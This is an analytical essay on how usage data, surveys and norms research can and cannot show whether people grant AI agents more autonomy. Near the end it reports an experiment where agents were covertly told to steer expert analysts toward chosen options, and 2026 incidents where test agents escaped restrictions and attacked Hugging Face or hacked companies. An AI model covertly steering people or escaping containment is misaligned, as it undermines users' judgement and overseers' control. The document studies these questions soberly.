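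The survey's last question was what people hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half described collaborating with AI on meaningful work or keeping a career that mattered, and just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. At least some people must have wanted both, which fits how programmers do the planning themselves and delegate writing the code. A person's overall automation share doesn't show whether they have delegated the parts of their work they wanted to.

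### What 58 firms say about checking and responsibility

For *Working with AI*, Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at companies that use Claude. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, the researchers spoke to leaders, middle managers and frontline staff at American firms, including law practices, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking company. They then classified nearly 300 uses of AI by how much value the firm reported and how much it had to reorganise.

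Inc. Russia reports that interviewees mentioned checking AI output more often than any other difficulty. The volume of output that people had to check came up 49 times, resistance from staff 43 times, and the need for expert review and testing 42 times. Sceptical customers came up 13 times and regulators four times. These counts don't show what share of firms had each difficulty, but they suggest that the review bottleneck seen in software companies also exists elsewhere.

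In 5% of the uses, checking the output cancelled out the time AI had saved. This could mean that checking is usually quick enough to be worthwhile, or equally that many firms check too little to notice the time it takes. We can't tell which from interviews about perceived value.

Managers and staff can disagree about how much checking is enough. Leaders at one company expected AI to let them avoid 90% of their planned hiring of claims processors. They thought two minutes per claim was now sufficient, but employees kept spending more than ten. Inc. Russia attributes this to fear of layoffs. The employees may also have doubted that two minutes was enough, particularly if they expected to be blamed for a bad decision.

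Under30CEO describes what may be the same case. A company introduced an automated approval process to double the output of its expert reviewers, but the reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering gift cards to those who complied. At another firm, managers withdrew an agent already in use because staff opposed it.

These cases complicate the usual reading of review data, because careful human review doesn't always mean that a company is cautious about AI. A log from the claims department would show careful oversight even though managers wanted less checking. The employees who kept it going had jobs to protect as well as claims to get right. At the software company whose pull requests He and colleagues studied, management's targets and automatic approvals reduced human review. Whether human review continues seems to depend partly on who controls it and what they stand to lose.

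Some firms dealt with responsibility by reorganising jobs. Under30CEO reports that the companies gaining most from AI broadened roles so that one person could be responsible for a whole workflow, and that one law firm paired junior staff with senior colleagues to review AI drafts. Giving one person the whole workflow makes it clearer who should catch mistakes, but it also removes handovers, so a second person is less likely to notice a mistake unless the firm adds a separate review, as the law firm did.

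Employees did not always have a free choice about using AI. Five of the companies said they had pushed out staff who refused to adopt AI tools, so high usage at such firms partly reflects a job requirement.

All 58 companies were Anthropic customers, so the researchers didn't hear why some firms had dropped Claude after trying it. They chose the companies for variety and don't claim that the sample represents the American economy. Interviewees were also talking to a supplier, but they still seem to have been willing to criticize, reporting no tangible benefit so far in 19% of the uses.

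Anthropic got a more favorable result from a conventional survey. In its *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, based on a late 2025 survey of more than 500 technical leaders, 80% said their investments in agents were already delivering measurable returns. Both findings can be true, because a company with one profitable agent and four unprofitable ones could still report measurable returns. The interviews are the better guide to how agents fit into everyday work because they covered each use separately and included frontline staff.

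### No trend yet in acceptable autonomy

The repeated questions from McKinsey and Stack Overflow track use, extent of use and trust, but not how much autonomy people consider acceptable, so growth in agent use can't be taken as a trend in that opinion. The closest measure is Stack Overflow's question about distrust, where answers became more cautious between 2024 and 2025. But a developer can distrust an agent's accuracy and still think it acceptable to let it run if tests catch the errors and she can undo the changes.

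Anthropic has questioned users several times, but the results don't establish a trend. Anthropic (2025) introduced a tool called Anthropic Interviewer with a study of 1,250 professionals. The company then used the tool to interview 81,000 Claude users in December 2025, and launched the Economic Index Survey in April 2026. The samples and formats differ, and either difference could explain a change in answers between studies.

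Repeating the April survey would only partly help, because its question about what AI could do entirely on its own will draw higher answers as models improve, even if nobody becomes more willing to leave them unsupervised. To measure that willingness, Anthropic would need to describe particular actions, such as refunding a hotel guest or changing live software, and ask the same kinds of people each year whether an agent should need approval first. The question would also have to specify the same agent reliability each year, because a respondent who accepts more autonomy in 2027 may otherwise be picturing a better agent.

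## Separating a change in users' choices from a change in what is counted

Directive conversations grew from 27% to 39% of Claude.ai use in 2025, and Anthropic concluded that "users increasingly entrust Claude with more autonomy". That may be true, but the share would also have grown if new users delegated more than existing ones, or if a new classifier labeled similar conversations differently. The first would be a *composition effect*, in which a change in the mix of users, tasks or products moves an average even when nobody behaves differently.

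### The cases side by side

The main datasets count different things in different populations, so they could disagree even if all of them were accurate.

| Case | Unit counted | Population | Sense of autonomy | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chat labels, 2025–2026 | Conversation | Claude.ai users in the sampled weeks | Whole tasks handed over | Up to August 2025, then down |
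| Anthropic, chat autonomy score, November 2025–February 2026 | Conversation | Claude.ai users in the sampled weeks | Decisions left to the AI | Up very slightly |
| Anthropic, chat by tenure, February 2026 | Conversation | Users of six months or more, and newer ones | Whole tasks handed over | Lower among longer-standing users |
| Anthropic, API labels, 2025–2026 | One request and response | Customers' software | Whole tasks handed over | Little change, then sharply down |
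| Anthropic, Claude Code run time, October 2025–January 2026 | Turn | All interactive users | Time without a person stepping in | Up for the longest turns, flat for the median |
| Anthropic, Claude Code by experience | Session or turn | People who joined after 19 September 2025 | Permission and intervention | More auto-approval and more interruptions among experienced users |
| Anthropic, own staff, August–December 2025 | Session | Employees | Intervention | Fewer interventions |
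| Chatterji and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Message | Consumer ChatGPT users | Requests for output | Down |
| Baumann and colleagues, 2026 | Session or turn | Developers who publish their logs | Who writes the code, and intervention | More code from agents, interruptions level |
| He and colleagues, 2024–2026 | Pull request | Developers at one company | Human review of finished work | Less review |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2025–2026 | Survey response | Staff of large organisations | Extent of use only | Up |
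| Anthropic, 58 companies, 2026 | Interview | Firms that use Claude | Checking, as staff describe it | No trend, since there was one round |

The two rows on tenure and experience compare different people at a single point in time, so they don't describe a trend. Several of the other rows show conflicting results partly because they measure different senses of autonomy.

An outside study shows how much the definition matters. Anthropic (2026) let three research groups query its usage data, though they saw only aggregated answers. One group, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that people set the direction while Claude assisted in nearly three-quarters of conversations. Anthropic's labels had put 44% of chat conversations in the automation group in February 2026. If both figures applied to the same conversations, nearly a fifth would have to be both automated and directed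 by a person. That is quite possible, because someone who asks for a translation sets the direction and also hands over the whole task.

### When work moves between products

Suppose people use two products, a chat site and an agent, and the balance between them changes:

| | Chat | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions, before | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of sessions, after | 50% | 50% | 100% |
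| Share delegated, before | 45% | 80% | 52% |
| Share delegated, after | 40% | 75% | 57.5% |

Delegation has fallen by five points in each product, yet the total has risen by 5.5 points. A standard formula splits the change into two parts:

change in total = Σ (average weight × change in rate) + Σ (average rate × change in weight)

A product's weight is its share of all sessions, and its rate is the percentage of its sessions that users delegate. Each average is the midpoint of the values at the two dates. The first sum multiplies each product's average weight by its change in rate, which gives the effect of changed behaviour within products as 0.65 × (−5) + 0.35 × (−5) = −5 points. The second multiplies each product's average rate by its change in weight, which gives the effect of the changed mix of products as 42.5 × (−0.30) + 77.5 × 0.30 = +10.5 points.

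The arithmetic is exact, but the word "behaviour" can mislead. A developer who used to paste code into a chat and now gives the same job to an agent has chosen to give AI more autonomy, but the formula counts this as a change in mix. If the extra agent sessions instead come from new customers who never used the chat site, the 10.5 points are a true composition effect. The session counts would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires records of which users moved from chat to agents.

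Nobody outside Anthropic can apply the formula to Claude as a whole, because Anthropic samples a million records each from chat and the API regardless of their actual volumes. Between August and November 2025, the automation share fell from 49% to 45% in chat and from 77% to about 75% in the API. The overall share could still have risen if usage had shifted enough toward the API. For example, if the API's share of all records had grown from 50% in August to 60% in November, the overall automation share would have stayed at 63%.

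Anthropic has published one such breakdown, of the gap in autonomy scores between Claude Code and the chat products. The method would be just as useful for comparing two dates.

The mix also changes within a product. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the paper that introduced the five labels, reports that the vast majority of feedback loops involved coding and debugging, with users pasting one error message after another into the chat. Task iteration often involved building the visible parts of websites. So when programmers leave chat for Claude Code, chat loses automated conversations if they take their debugging with them and collaborative ones if they take their website work.

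### Newcomers, and why tenure points two ways

New users can have a similar effect. Suppose experienced users of a coding agent auto-approve 40% of their sessions, and an equal number of newcomers join who use the agent just as much but auto-approve 20% of theirs. The average falls to 30%, although no one has become more cautious. If the experienced users went up to 45% and the newcomers to 25%, the average would be 35%, still below the original 40% even though both groups had loosened their control.

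Claude Code's user base has grown on that scale. It doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic. The new users probably used it less than established users did, which would have reduced the effect.

In chat, an influx of beginners pushes the figures the other way, because newer users are more directive. If a chat site had only longer-standing users, whose directive share is 29.4%, and an equal number of newcomers joined, whose share is 38.1%, the average would rise to about 34%. The same surge in sign-ups could therefore look like growing delegation in chat and growing caution in Claude Code.

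The two tenure findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because they concern different people and actions and measure experience differently. The chat study counts months since sign-up, while the coding study counts sessions. The coding study includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it appeared five months after that date. Even someone with 750 Claude Code sessions would therefore be a newer user under the chat study's six-month rule, unless they also had an older chat account.

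A directive label also describes how a conversation unfolds, whereas auto-approval is a permission. A developer who sends fifteen prompts to refine a web page with approval requests turned off is both iterating and auto-approving. Experienced users of both products may therefore share a habit of letting the AI finish a step and then reacting to the result. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users is consistent with this, but the idea can't be fully tested in chat, which has no approval step.

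Part of the contrast comes from differences between the products. Claude Code used to require manual approval by default, so users could only loosen control from there, whereas chat has no equivalent starting point. Anthropic also notes that the shift away from step-by-step approval may be slower or take a different form outside software, where checking a result may take as much expertise as producing it.

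Experienced users may also have moved their most delegable work out of chat. For example, a user who has 100 chat conversations a month, 38 of them directive, might move 15 coding jobs to Claude Code, 13 of which would have been directive. Her directive share in chat would fall to 25 out of 85, or 29.4%, the same as the figure for longer-standing users, although she hands over the same jobs as before. Migration could therefore account for the whole gap, but only if the average longer-standing user had moved a lot of work, nearly all of it directive. This explanation also fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that operations in git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code, were among the chat requests whose users had the longest average tenure. Experienced users had therefore not moved all their coding out of chat.

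A difference in how much people use Claude for work explains less of the 8.7-point gap in directive use between longer-standing and newer users. According to OwnYourAI, a vendor's page that relays the March 2026 figures, work made up 48.9% of conversations among longer-standing users and 41.6% among newer ones, a difference of 7.3 points. Even if users delegated every non-work conversation and no work conversation, that difference would account for only 7.3 of the 8.7 points. If the rate of directive use differed by a more realistic 20 points between work and non-work conversations, it would account for about 1.5. Narrower differences in task, such as haikus versus manuscripts, could still matter a good deal.

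### When the classifier makes mistakes

A model labels the conversations behind many of these figures, and its errors affect both levels and trends. Two numbers describe the errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly automated conversations that the model labels as automated. *Specificity* is the share of all other conversations that it correctly labels as something else. The observed share is then

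observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, an observed automation share of 45% means a true share of about 47%. If the next classifier has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.86, the observed share rises two points to about 47%, even though people use the product in the same way.

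A change this small would be hard to catch by hand, because the classifier's overall accuracy in the example falls only from about 88% to 86%. With separate samples, researchers would need to check about 4,000 conversations for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Having both models label the same conversations is much easier. Anthropic found a four-point difference when it relabelled its August 2025 chats. If specificity alone caused that difference, specificity would have had to differ by about eight points, twice as much as in the example.

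Errors that stay the same over time make real changes look smaller. With the first pair of values, the observed share moves only 0.75 points for each point of true change, so an observed fall of four points would mean a real fall of more than five.

The published checks don't supply the numbers this correction needs:

| Classifier | Published check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat labels, early 2025 | Human raters judged 90.7% of labels optimal | Separate error rates for automation and augmentation |
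| Type of work in Claude Code | Over 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in telemetry | A comparable check on who made the decisions |
| Human involvement in API tool calls | "No human involved" was nearly always correct, but "human involved" sometimes wasn't | The size of the second error |

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* reports the 90.7% figure, which implies that about 9% of labels were less than ideal. Some of those would be mix-ups between directive conversations and feedback loops, which don't affect the automation share, and others would cancel out. So the automation share could be almost right or as much as nine points off. The check also predates Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the August and November conversations. It is reassuring about the first sample but can't rule out a shift of a few points between later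 ones.

Anthropic reports that its classifiers for Claude Code agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions. This is a weak standard, because two models can make the same mistakes. Anthropic adds that these sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

For API tool calls, the formula can at least indicate the size of the error. Sensitivity seems close to 1, so Anthropic's observed 73% human involvement would correspond to a true share of 66% if specificity were 0.80, or 70% if it were 0.90. Both specificities are guesses, but they suggest that modest classifier errors would lower the estimate by several points and still leave human involvement in most calls.

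A classifier can also become less accurate when people's conversations change, even if the model and the question stay the same. A classifier tuned on programmers' conversations from early 2025 might make different mistakes on conversations about party planning in 2026. The outside groups in the 2026 pilot tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose text they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic's own teams revise their questions over weeks, but the company acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

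The definitions may have drifted too. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, a feedback loop meant "task completion guided by environmental feedback", such as an error message from a program. By June 2026, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop was a request to make an email more casual. This resembles the original example of task iteration, in which a user asks Claude to add metrics to a marketing plan. Anthropic may have changed only its description of the label, not the classifier's instructions. If the instructions also changed, some conversations would have moved from task iteration, which counts as augmentation, to feedback loop, which counts as automation.

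### Harder tasks, new defaults and unusual weeks

People delegate some tasks far more than others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) lists 27% of Claude conversations about searching for information as automated, compared with 58% of those about adapting text to fit music. If ten in every hundred conversations moved from the first task to the second, the overall automation share would rise by about three points, even if the rate for each task stayed the same.

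Sorting work into types doesn't fully solve this, because the work changes within each type. Anthropic estimated that the value of an average Claude Code session rose between October 2025 and April 2026 by 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. A session spent fixing code in April was therefore probably a bigger job than one in October. The average across all sessions rose by only 27%, which suggests that the mix shifted towards lower-value kinds of work or that other kinds gained less.

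Harder tasks also push the measures of autonomy in opposite directions, because they bring both longer turns and more interruptions. A developer whose attitude never changes would seem more trusting by one measure and more cautious by the other as her projects get harder. Faster text generation also shortens turns. A setting that makes Claude Opus 4.6 generate text 2.5 times as quickly would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the whole turn were spent generating text.

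Product defaults, which both suppliers and administrators set, can outweigh all of these effects. According to Anthropic, Garner Health, a Claude customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. That single management decision might appear in the logs as 550 people giving up manual approval.

Even a user's own settings can misrepresent how much autonomy the agent has. Auto mode ignores permission rules broad enough to let an agent run almost any code, but leaves them in the settings file and applies them again when the user switches to another mode. A researcher who counted these rules would conclude that the user lets the agent run anything, when a classifier was reviewing those commands.

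School terms might explain differences between the weeks of chats that Anthropic sampled in August, November and February. Weekends can't explain them, because each sample included one weekend. If coursework were 15 points more automated than everything else, the seven-point fall in its share of chats between November and February would alone cut the automation share by about one point, as much as that share fell. Less coursework could equally raise the automation share, because *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* found that geometry problems were often directive but that general education had the highest share of learning conversations. Comparing one February with the next would avoid most of this problem, but the original chat series ended before its second February.

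### A study that could isolate choice

The best way to remove the effect of newcomers is to follow the same people over time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual employees and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. A study of autonomy would track how each person's supervision of those tools changes.

Anthropic has already linked its 2026 survey to samples of each respondent's sessions, so it could draw another 20 sessions from the same people every three months. If someone moved her coding from chat to an agent, her record would show a change in her own habits, whereas now her coding would disappear from one data series and appear in another.

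Twenty sessions are too few to say much about one person, but across 1,000 people, sampling error from the choice of sessions would be only about one point either way, so changes like those in the published chat series would be detectable.

Some participants will stop using Claude, and the study should report how they behaved before they left. Comparing each person only with their own earlier record avoids survivorship bias in the trend, but the results then describe only people who stayed.

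The study also needs a fixed set of task types. To measure inflation, statisticians track the prices of roughly the same basket of goods each month, so that a shift from bread to cake doesn't look like a rise in prices. Researchers could similarly choose a set of narrow tasks, such as editing a business email, repairing a failed software test and building a one-page website, and keep each task's weight constant. They would also have to record the size of each job, given how much Claude Code tasks grew within each type.

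For every session, the records should include the model, the product version, the permission mode, the rules in force, and whether the user, an administrator or the supplier chose the mode. Whenever the classifier changes, the old and new versions should label the same conversations, and people should read those on which the two disagree. This could include only users who had agreed to it, which would make the sample less representative. Anthropic already uses data from such users' accounts to study harmful actions in Claude Code.

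Following the same users over time doesn't separate the effect of experience from the effects of other changes during that period. Between January and June, a user gains practice, but the model also improves and her colleagues' habits change. Adding a new group of users every few months would help, because researchers could compare people who reach their 200th session in March with those who reach it in September. Researchers would still need further assumptions to separate the effects completely, because the date of a session is always the sign-up date plus the time since sign-up.

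Researchers could run a partial test with existing records of the August 2026 change of default, because Anthropic applied it to the Team plan before the Enterprise plan. They could measure how much turn length changed on the Team plan and subtract the change on the Enterprise plan over the same weeks. A new model or the end of the summer holidays would affect both groups, so much of the remaining difference would come from the default. This assumes that turn length would otherwise have changed by the same amount on both plans, which researchers could check using data from the months before August.

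Anthropic could measure preferences more directly with an experiment that starts new users in Manual or auto mode at random and records which one they are using three months later. Suppose 60% of those who started in auto mode were still in it, and 35% of those who started in Manual had switched to auto. If nobody switches just to defy the default, about 35% of users want auto mode whichever way they start, 40% want Manual, and the other 25% stay in whichever mode they start in. If Anthropic repeated the experiment a year later with the same model and similar users, and 50% of those who started in Manual switched to auto, more people would be choosing to let the agent act without asking.

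## What usage data can and cannot say about norms

An experiment with randomly assigned defaults could show that more people want their agents to act without asking, but not that a norm had changed, because a permission setting doesn't record what people expect of one another. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms is precise enough to turn into survey questions.

### When a common practice is a social norm

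*A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) applies that account to child marriage. It defines a social norm as a shared practice that people follow because of two kinds of belief about others. *Empirical expectations* are beliefs about what other people do. *Normative expectations* are beliefs about what other people think one should do, and whether they might punish someone who doesn't. People must also have a *conditional preference*, meaning they prefer to follow the practice because they hold these expectations and would act differently if the expectations changed.

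Only some people's conduct and opinions count, and Bicchieri and colleagues call these people the *reference network*. A programmer's network might consist of her team and a few developers she follows online.

Suppose all eight developers in a team turn off approval prompts. The practice could belong to any of five categories, depending on their motives:

| Category | Why a developer turns off the prompts | What might change her mind |
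|---|---|---|
| Rational response | They cost her more time than they save, whatever others do | A cheaper way to check |
| Custom | She learned to set up the agent that way, and nobody remembers why | Learning that the original reason no longer holds |
| Moral rule | She believes good engineers should judge finished work and leave the agent alone until then | A change in her own convictions |
| Descriptive norm | Her colleagues do it, and she wants to work as they do | A change in what colleagues do |
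| Social norm | Her colleagues do it and would disapprove if she held up the work | A change in what colleagues do and think |

The logs would contain the same eight settings in every case, and also if all eight developers privately thought somebody should read the commands but each assumed the others would find this fussy. Bicchieri and colleagues call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Such a practice could look settled in the data and still end after one frank conversation.

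What people do can also differ from what they consider proper. Earlier research suggested that people mostly delegate work with little at stake and do consequential tasks themselves. But one of the outside groups that queried Anthropic's usage data found that people brought more high-stakes work to Claude than expected. The conversations alone can't show whether these users are breaking a norm against delegating such work or following a norm that allows them to get help as long as they make the final decision.

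### Survey questions for AI autonomy

Many surveys of social practices ask what people know, think and do, but not what they believe about others. Bicchieri and colleagues argue that these surveys therefore miss what distinguishes a norm. The published surveys on AI have much the same gap. Shinde's *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year* reports Anthropic's claim that no major AI company had previously asked users directly how they use AI and how they feel about it, and both of those questions are about the respondent.

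Bicchieri and colleagues list five questions as a minimum. Adapted to one specific use of a coding agent, they might read:

| What it measures | Question for a developer |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | In the past month, did you let an agent change live software before anyone had read the change? |
| Practical reasons | What are the advantages and disadvantages of this for you? |
| Empirical expectation | Out of 100 developers at your company, how many did this in the past month? |
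| Personal normative belief | Is it acceptable to do this? |
| Normative expectation | Out of 100 developers at your company, how many think it is acceptable? |

If developers have strong practical reasons for the practice, it may be a rational response. If they have neither strong reasons nor strong convictions but expect most colleagues to do it, it is probably a norm. If they also expect colleagues to approve, it is probably a social norm. If 30% of a company's developers find the practice acceptable but their average guess is that 75% do, the company has pluralistic ignorance. These diagnoses are provisional because one person can have several motives at once.

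Developers may not answer honestly if their employer forbids the practice. Bicchieri and colleagues recommend *randomised response*, in which each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" on tails and answers truthfully on heads. Nobody can then tell whether an individual's "yes" came from the coin toss. Only about half the sample is asked to answer truthfully, so the true share of "no" is about twice the observed share. If 30% of 1,000 developers say that unread changes to live software are not acceptable, about 60% really think so. The method is less precise than a direct question, with a margin of error of about six percentage points instead of three.

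Guesses about colleagues have a different weakness, because people may not think hard about them or may assume that others share their views. Researchers can pay for accurate guesses, although some studies find that payment makes little difference. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) combined the two kinds of question by first asking people what they considered appropriate, without payment, and then paying them to predict the distribution of those answers. Kimbrough (2024) points out in *Measuring Norms* that people have no incentive to be truthful in the unpaid step, so they might answer to look good. Respondents would then earn money for predicting what colleagues claim to approve of, which may differ from what they do approve of. Randomised response in the unpaid step might reduce the problem.

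To establish a conditional preference, researchers have to change people's expectations and see whether their behavior changes too, since even accurate answers wouldn't be enough. A company could randomly assign developers to see a true figure either from teams that read most agent changes before release or from teams that read few. If the two groups later chose different permission modes, their choices would depend on what they believed others did.

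Such an experiment should also allow for more than one respectable way to supervise. Bicchieri and colleagues describe a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10 with another. Only 12% of proposers openly took $8 for themselves, while 44% split the money equally and 44% chose a coin flip between an equal split and $8 for themselves, which looks fair but gives the proposer more on average. Developers may similarly agree that they should supervise an agent, and then pick whichever form takes the least effort.

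### Four readings of rising delegation

Where delegation has risen, at least four explanations are available, and each predicts something beyond the rise itself.

| Reading | Why people delegate more | What else the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Cautious users copy less cautious ones to keep up | Cautious users loosen control after their rivals do, even where AI makes as many mistakes as before |
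| Better oversight | Users learn which checks are worth making | Fewer approvals, but no fall in the share of mistakes that users catch |
| Reliability | Users trust AI where it has proved dependable | More delegation on the tasks where AI has improved, and less after failures |
| Slow habits | Routines change gradually, whatever models can do | Steady change that lags behind capability, with few jumps when new models appear |

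The slow-habits reading draws on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed at which people and organisations adapt limits how fast AI spreads.

There is good evidence of pressure to delegate, but it comes from inside firms. The software company that doubled its output did so on management's orders, and five of the 58 firms in Anthropic's interviews pushed out staff who refused to use AI. Developers' growing use of tools they trust less is also consistent with such pressure. The central claim of the competition reading is that cautious firms loosen their controls because bolder rivals have done so, and none of this evidence shows that. If firms do behave this way, the practice would be hard to reverse. Every firm might prefer that all of them checked more, but any firm that started alone would fall behind its rivals, and Bicchieri's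 account implies that they would have to change together.

More auto-approval among experienced users fits both competition and better oversight. Their higher interruption rate supports better oversight only if the interruptions catch what matters. An experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026 gives reason to doubt that they do. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts with experience in causal inference used Claude Code to decide whether a fictional advisory programme for farms should expand. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, the researchers had secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

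The analysts took the agent's option in 86% of choices, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no influence. If the agent determined some choices outright and had no effect on the rest, it determined about 72% of all choices. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited the AI. Of those who answered a final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

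These analysts were closely involved in the work and would probably look like careful supervisors in any usage log. But both options were defensible, so accepting the agent's choice was not a mistake, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have missed a real error. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* also notes that the experiment covered a single task with agents set up to take sides. The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts did too, compared with 36% otherwise. In a group of 50, that difference could easily be due to chance.

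Six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without AI made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 were less experienced on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors. Still, following an agent's advice can improve the work even as it weakens independent judgement.

Anthropic's own staff intervened less while Claude succeeded more often on their hardest tasks, which supports the view that people supervise less because the model has become more reliable. The longest Claude Code runs lengthened smoothly, which fits both this explanation and slowly changing habits, because people may need months of use to learn that a model has improved. Comparing tasks would help separate the two. Growing trust should loosen supervision mainly on tasks where the model improved, while changing habits should loosen it at a similar pace on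 tasks where the model didn't.

The concentration of agents in software is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic found that no other field accounted for more than a few percent of the tool calls in its API sample. Programmers may have changed their habits first, but they can also test an agent's work more easily than most people can, which gives them better evidence of its reliability.

The rapid growth of vibe coding and of daily agent use among developers is hard to explain by slow habits alone. Slow habits could still explain how much control users keep, because using a tool more is different from giving up control of it. The steady rate of interruptions and objections in public logs of coding sessions is consistent with this explanation.

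### The least cautious users

The risk from autonomous agents may come mostly from a few users, whom averages hide. Suppose 99 people each let an agent take ten unsupervised actions a week, with a one-in-a-million chance of serious damage per action. A hundredth person runs agents that take 10,000 unsupervised actions a week, each with a one-in-100,000 chance. That person accounts for about 99% of the expected damage. If she doubles her agents' activity, the expected damage nearly doubles, but the median number of actions per person stays at ten.

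Company data can leave out some uses of agents altogether, because Anthropic's privacy rules remove clusters with too few separate customers. A firm running thousands of unsupervised agents counts as one customer, so a task that only this firm gives to agents would not appear in the data, even if it produced millions of calls.

Anthropic's chart of risk and autonomy plots the average for each cluster of similar actions, and the corner where both are high is "sparsely populated but not empty". If a cluster contains 990 routine server checks and ten unsupervised changes to a hospital's system, its average risk will be close to that of a server check. Anthropic acknowledges that its reassuring averages can obscure deployments at the frontier.

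Rare behaviour is also hard to track over time. A use that makes up one in 100,000 records would appear about ten times in a sample of a million. If its rate doubled by the next sample, it would appear about 20 times, but the difference would often not be statistically significant. A larger sample would help only if it included scheduled jobs that run with nobody present, which Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code left out.

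Companies could reveal more about these users without identifying them. They could publish the share of all unsupervised actions that comes from the most active 1% of accounts, report interactive and scheduled runs separately, and state what share of activity fell into clusters too small to release. If that last share grew, outsiders could infer that unusual uses were becoming more common, though not what they were.

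Developers may hear a lot about the least cautious users. Someone who runs twenty agents overnight has more reason to post about it online than someone who reads each command. If developers judge their peers by such posts, they will overestimate how much autonomy is normal. Surveys could detect this error by asking developers about their empirical expectations, meaning what they believe others do, and comparing the answers with the true figures.

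### When the measurements change expectations

Published usage figures may affect the behaviour they describe, and the effect depends on which figure people see and what they believed before. A developer who assumed that nearly everyone reads each command may be surprised to learn that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more than 40% of sessions. If her preference depends on what others do, she has a reason to loosen her own settings. Another developer, who thought other people's agents ran for hours, may be reassured that the median turn lasts less than a minute.

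News coverage emphasizes some figures more than others. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* presented the longer runs under a heading about people not using Claude Code's "full potential". Its heading for the rise in interruptions was that experienced users don't intervene much more often, whereas Anthropic had presented the same rise as a sign of active monitoring. Depending on which account they read, people might conclude that experienced users watch their agents or that they mostly don't.

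Anthropic goes further than reporting usage figures when it claims a deployment overhang, meaning that the latitude people grant models "lags behind" what the models can handle. Strictly, this is a claim about models and doesn't imply that anyone ought to grant more latitude, but a manager could easily take it to mean that her staff are too cautious. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote a similar view. All three companies have a commercial interest in heavier use of AI.

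Anthropic's study also argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and it warns policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. There is a reasonable case for this advice, since people often approve prompts without much attention. But it is also an attempt to influence what counts as adequate supervision, published alongside the data that others use to judge whether supervision is changing. Wilmers and colleagues similarly suggest that Anthropic could be "a leading indicator" for the wider economy, which shapes what readers expect their competitors to do soon.

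A company's opinion doesn't by itself create a normative expectation. On Bicchieri's account, it affects a developer's norms only if she thinks that people in her reference network, such as her manager or the senior engineer who reviews her code, agree with it. It may also influence her less than what she sees others do. Bicchieri and Xiao's *Do the Right Thing* examines cases where normative expectations conflict with what people see others do, as when people agree that corruption is wrong but see it everywhere. Bicchieri and colleagues cite that work when they say that people seldom care only about what others think should be done. A firm that tells its staff to review everything an agent does, but praises the team that ships fastest, may find that staff copy that team.

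No one appears to have published a test of whether usage figures have changed how people supervise AI. If they have, later usage data will partly reflect the publicity given to earlier figures. An experiment that showed developers different true figures would measure this effect directly.

### Did users respond to the 2026 security incidents?

TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change* reports that days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had hacked companies during evaluations in which engineers had mistakenly given them internet access.

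If trust follows reliability, users should have tightened permissions after such public failures. If competition drives their choices, they should have tightened them little, because a firm that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. If users are getting better at oversight, they should have restricted the specific powers involved, such as network access and stored passwords, and left harmless file edits alone. If habits change slowly, permissions should have changed little in the first few months, so the data from that period would look nearly the same as under competition.

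No published survey or telemetry appears to show whether users or firms changed their agents' permissions afterwards. OpenAI said it would restrict internet access, isolate its test environments more thoroughly and monitor its models' reasoning more closely, but those are a developer's controls on its own research. Kennedy (2026), in *Agentic containment escapes*, offers lessons and preventive steps for the industry, which are advice about what firms should do.

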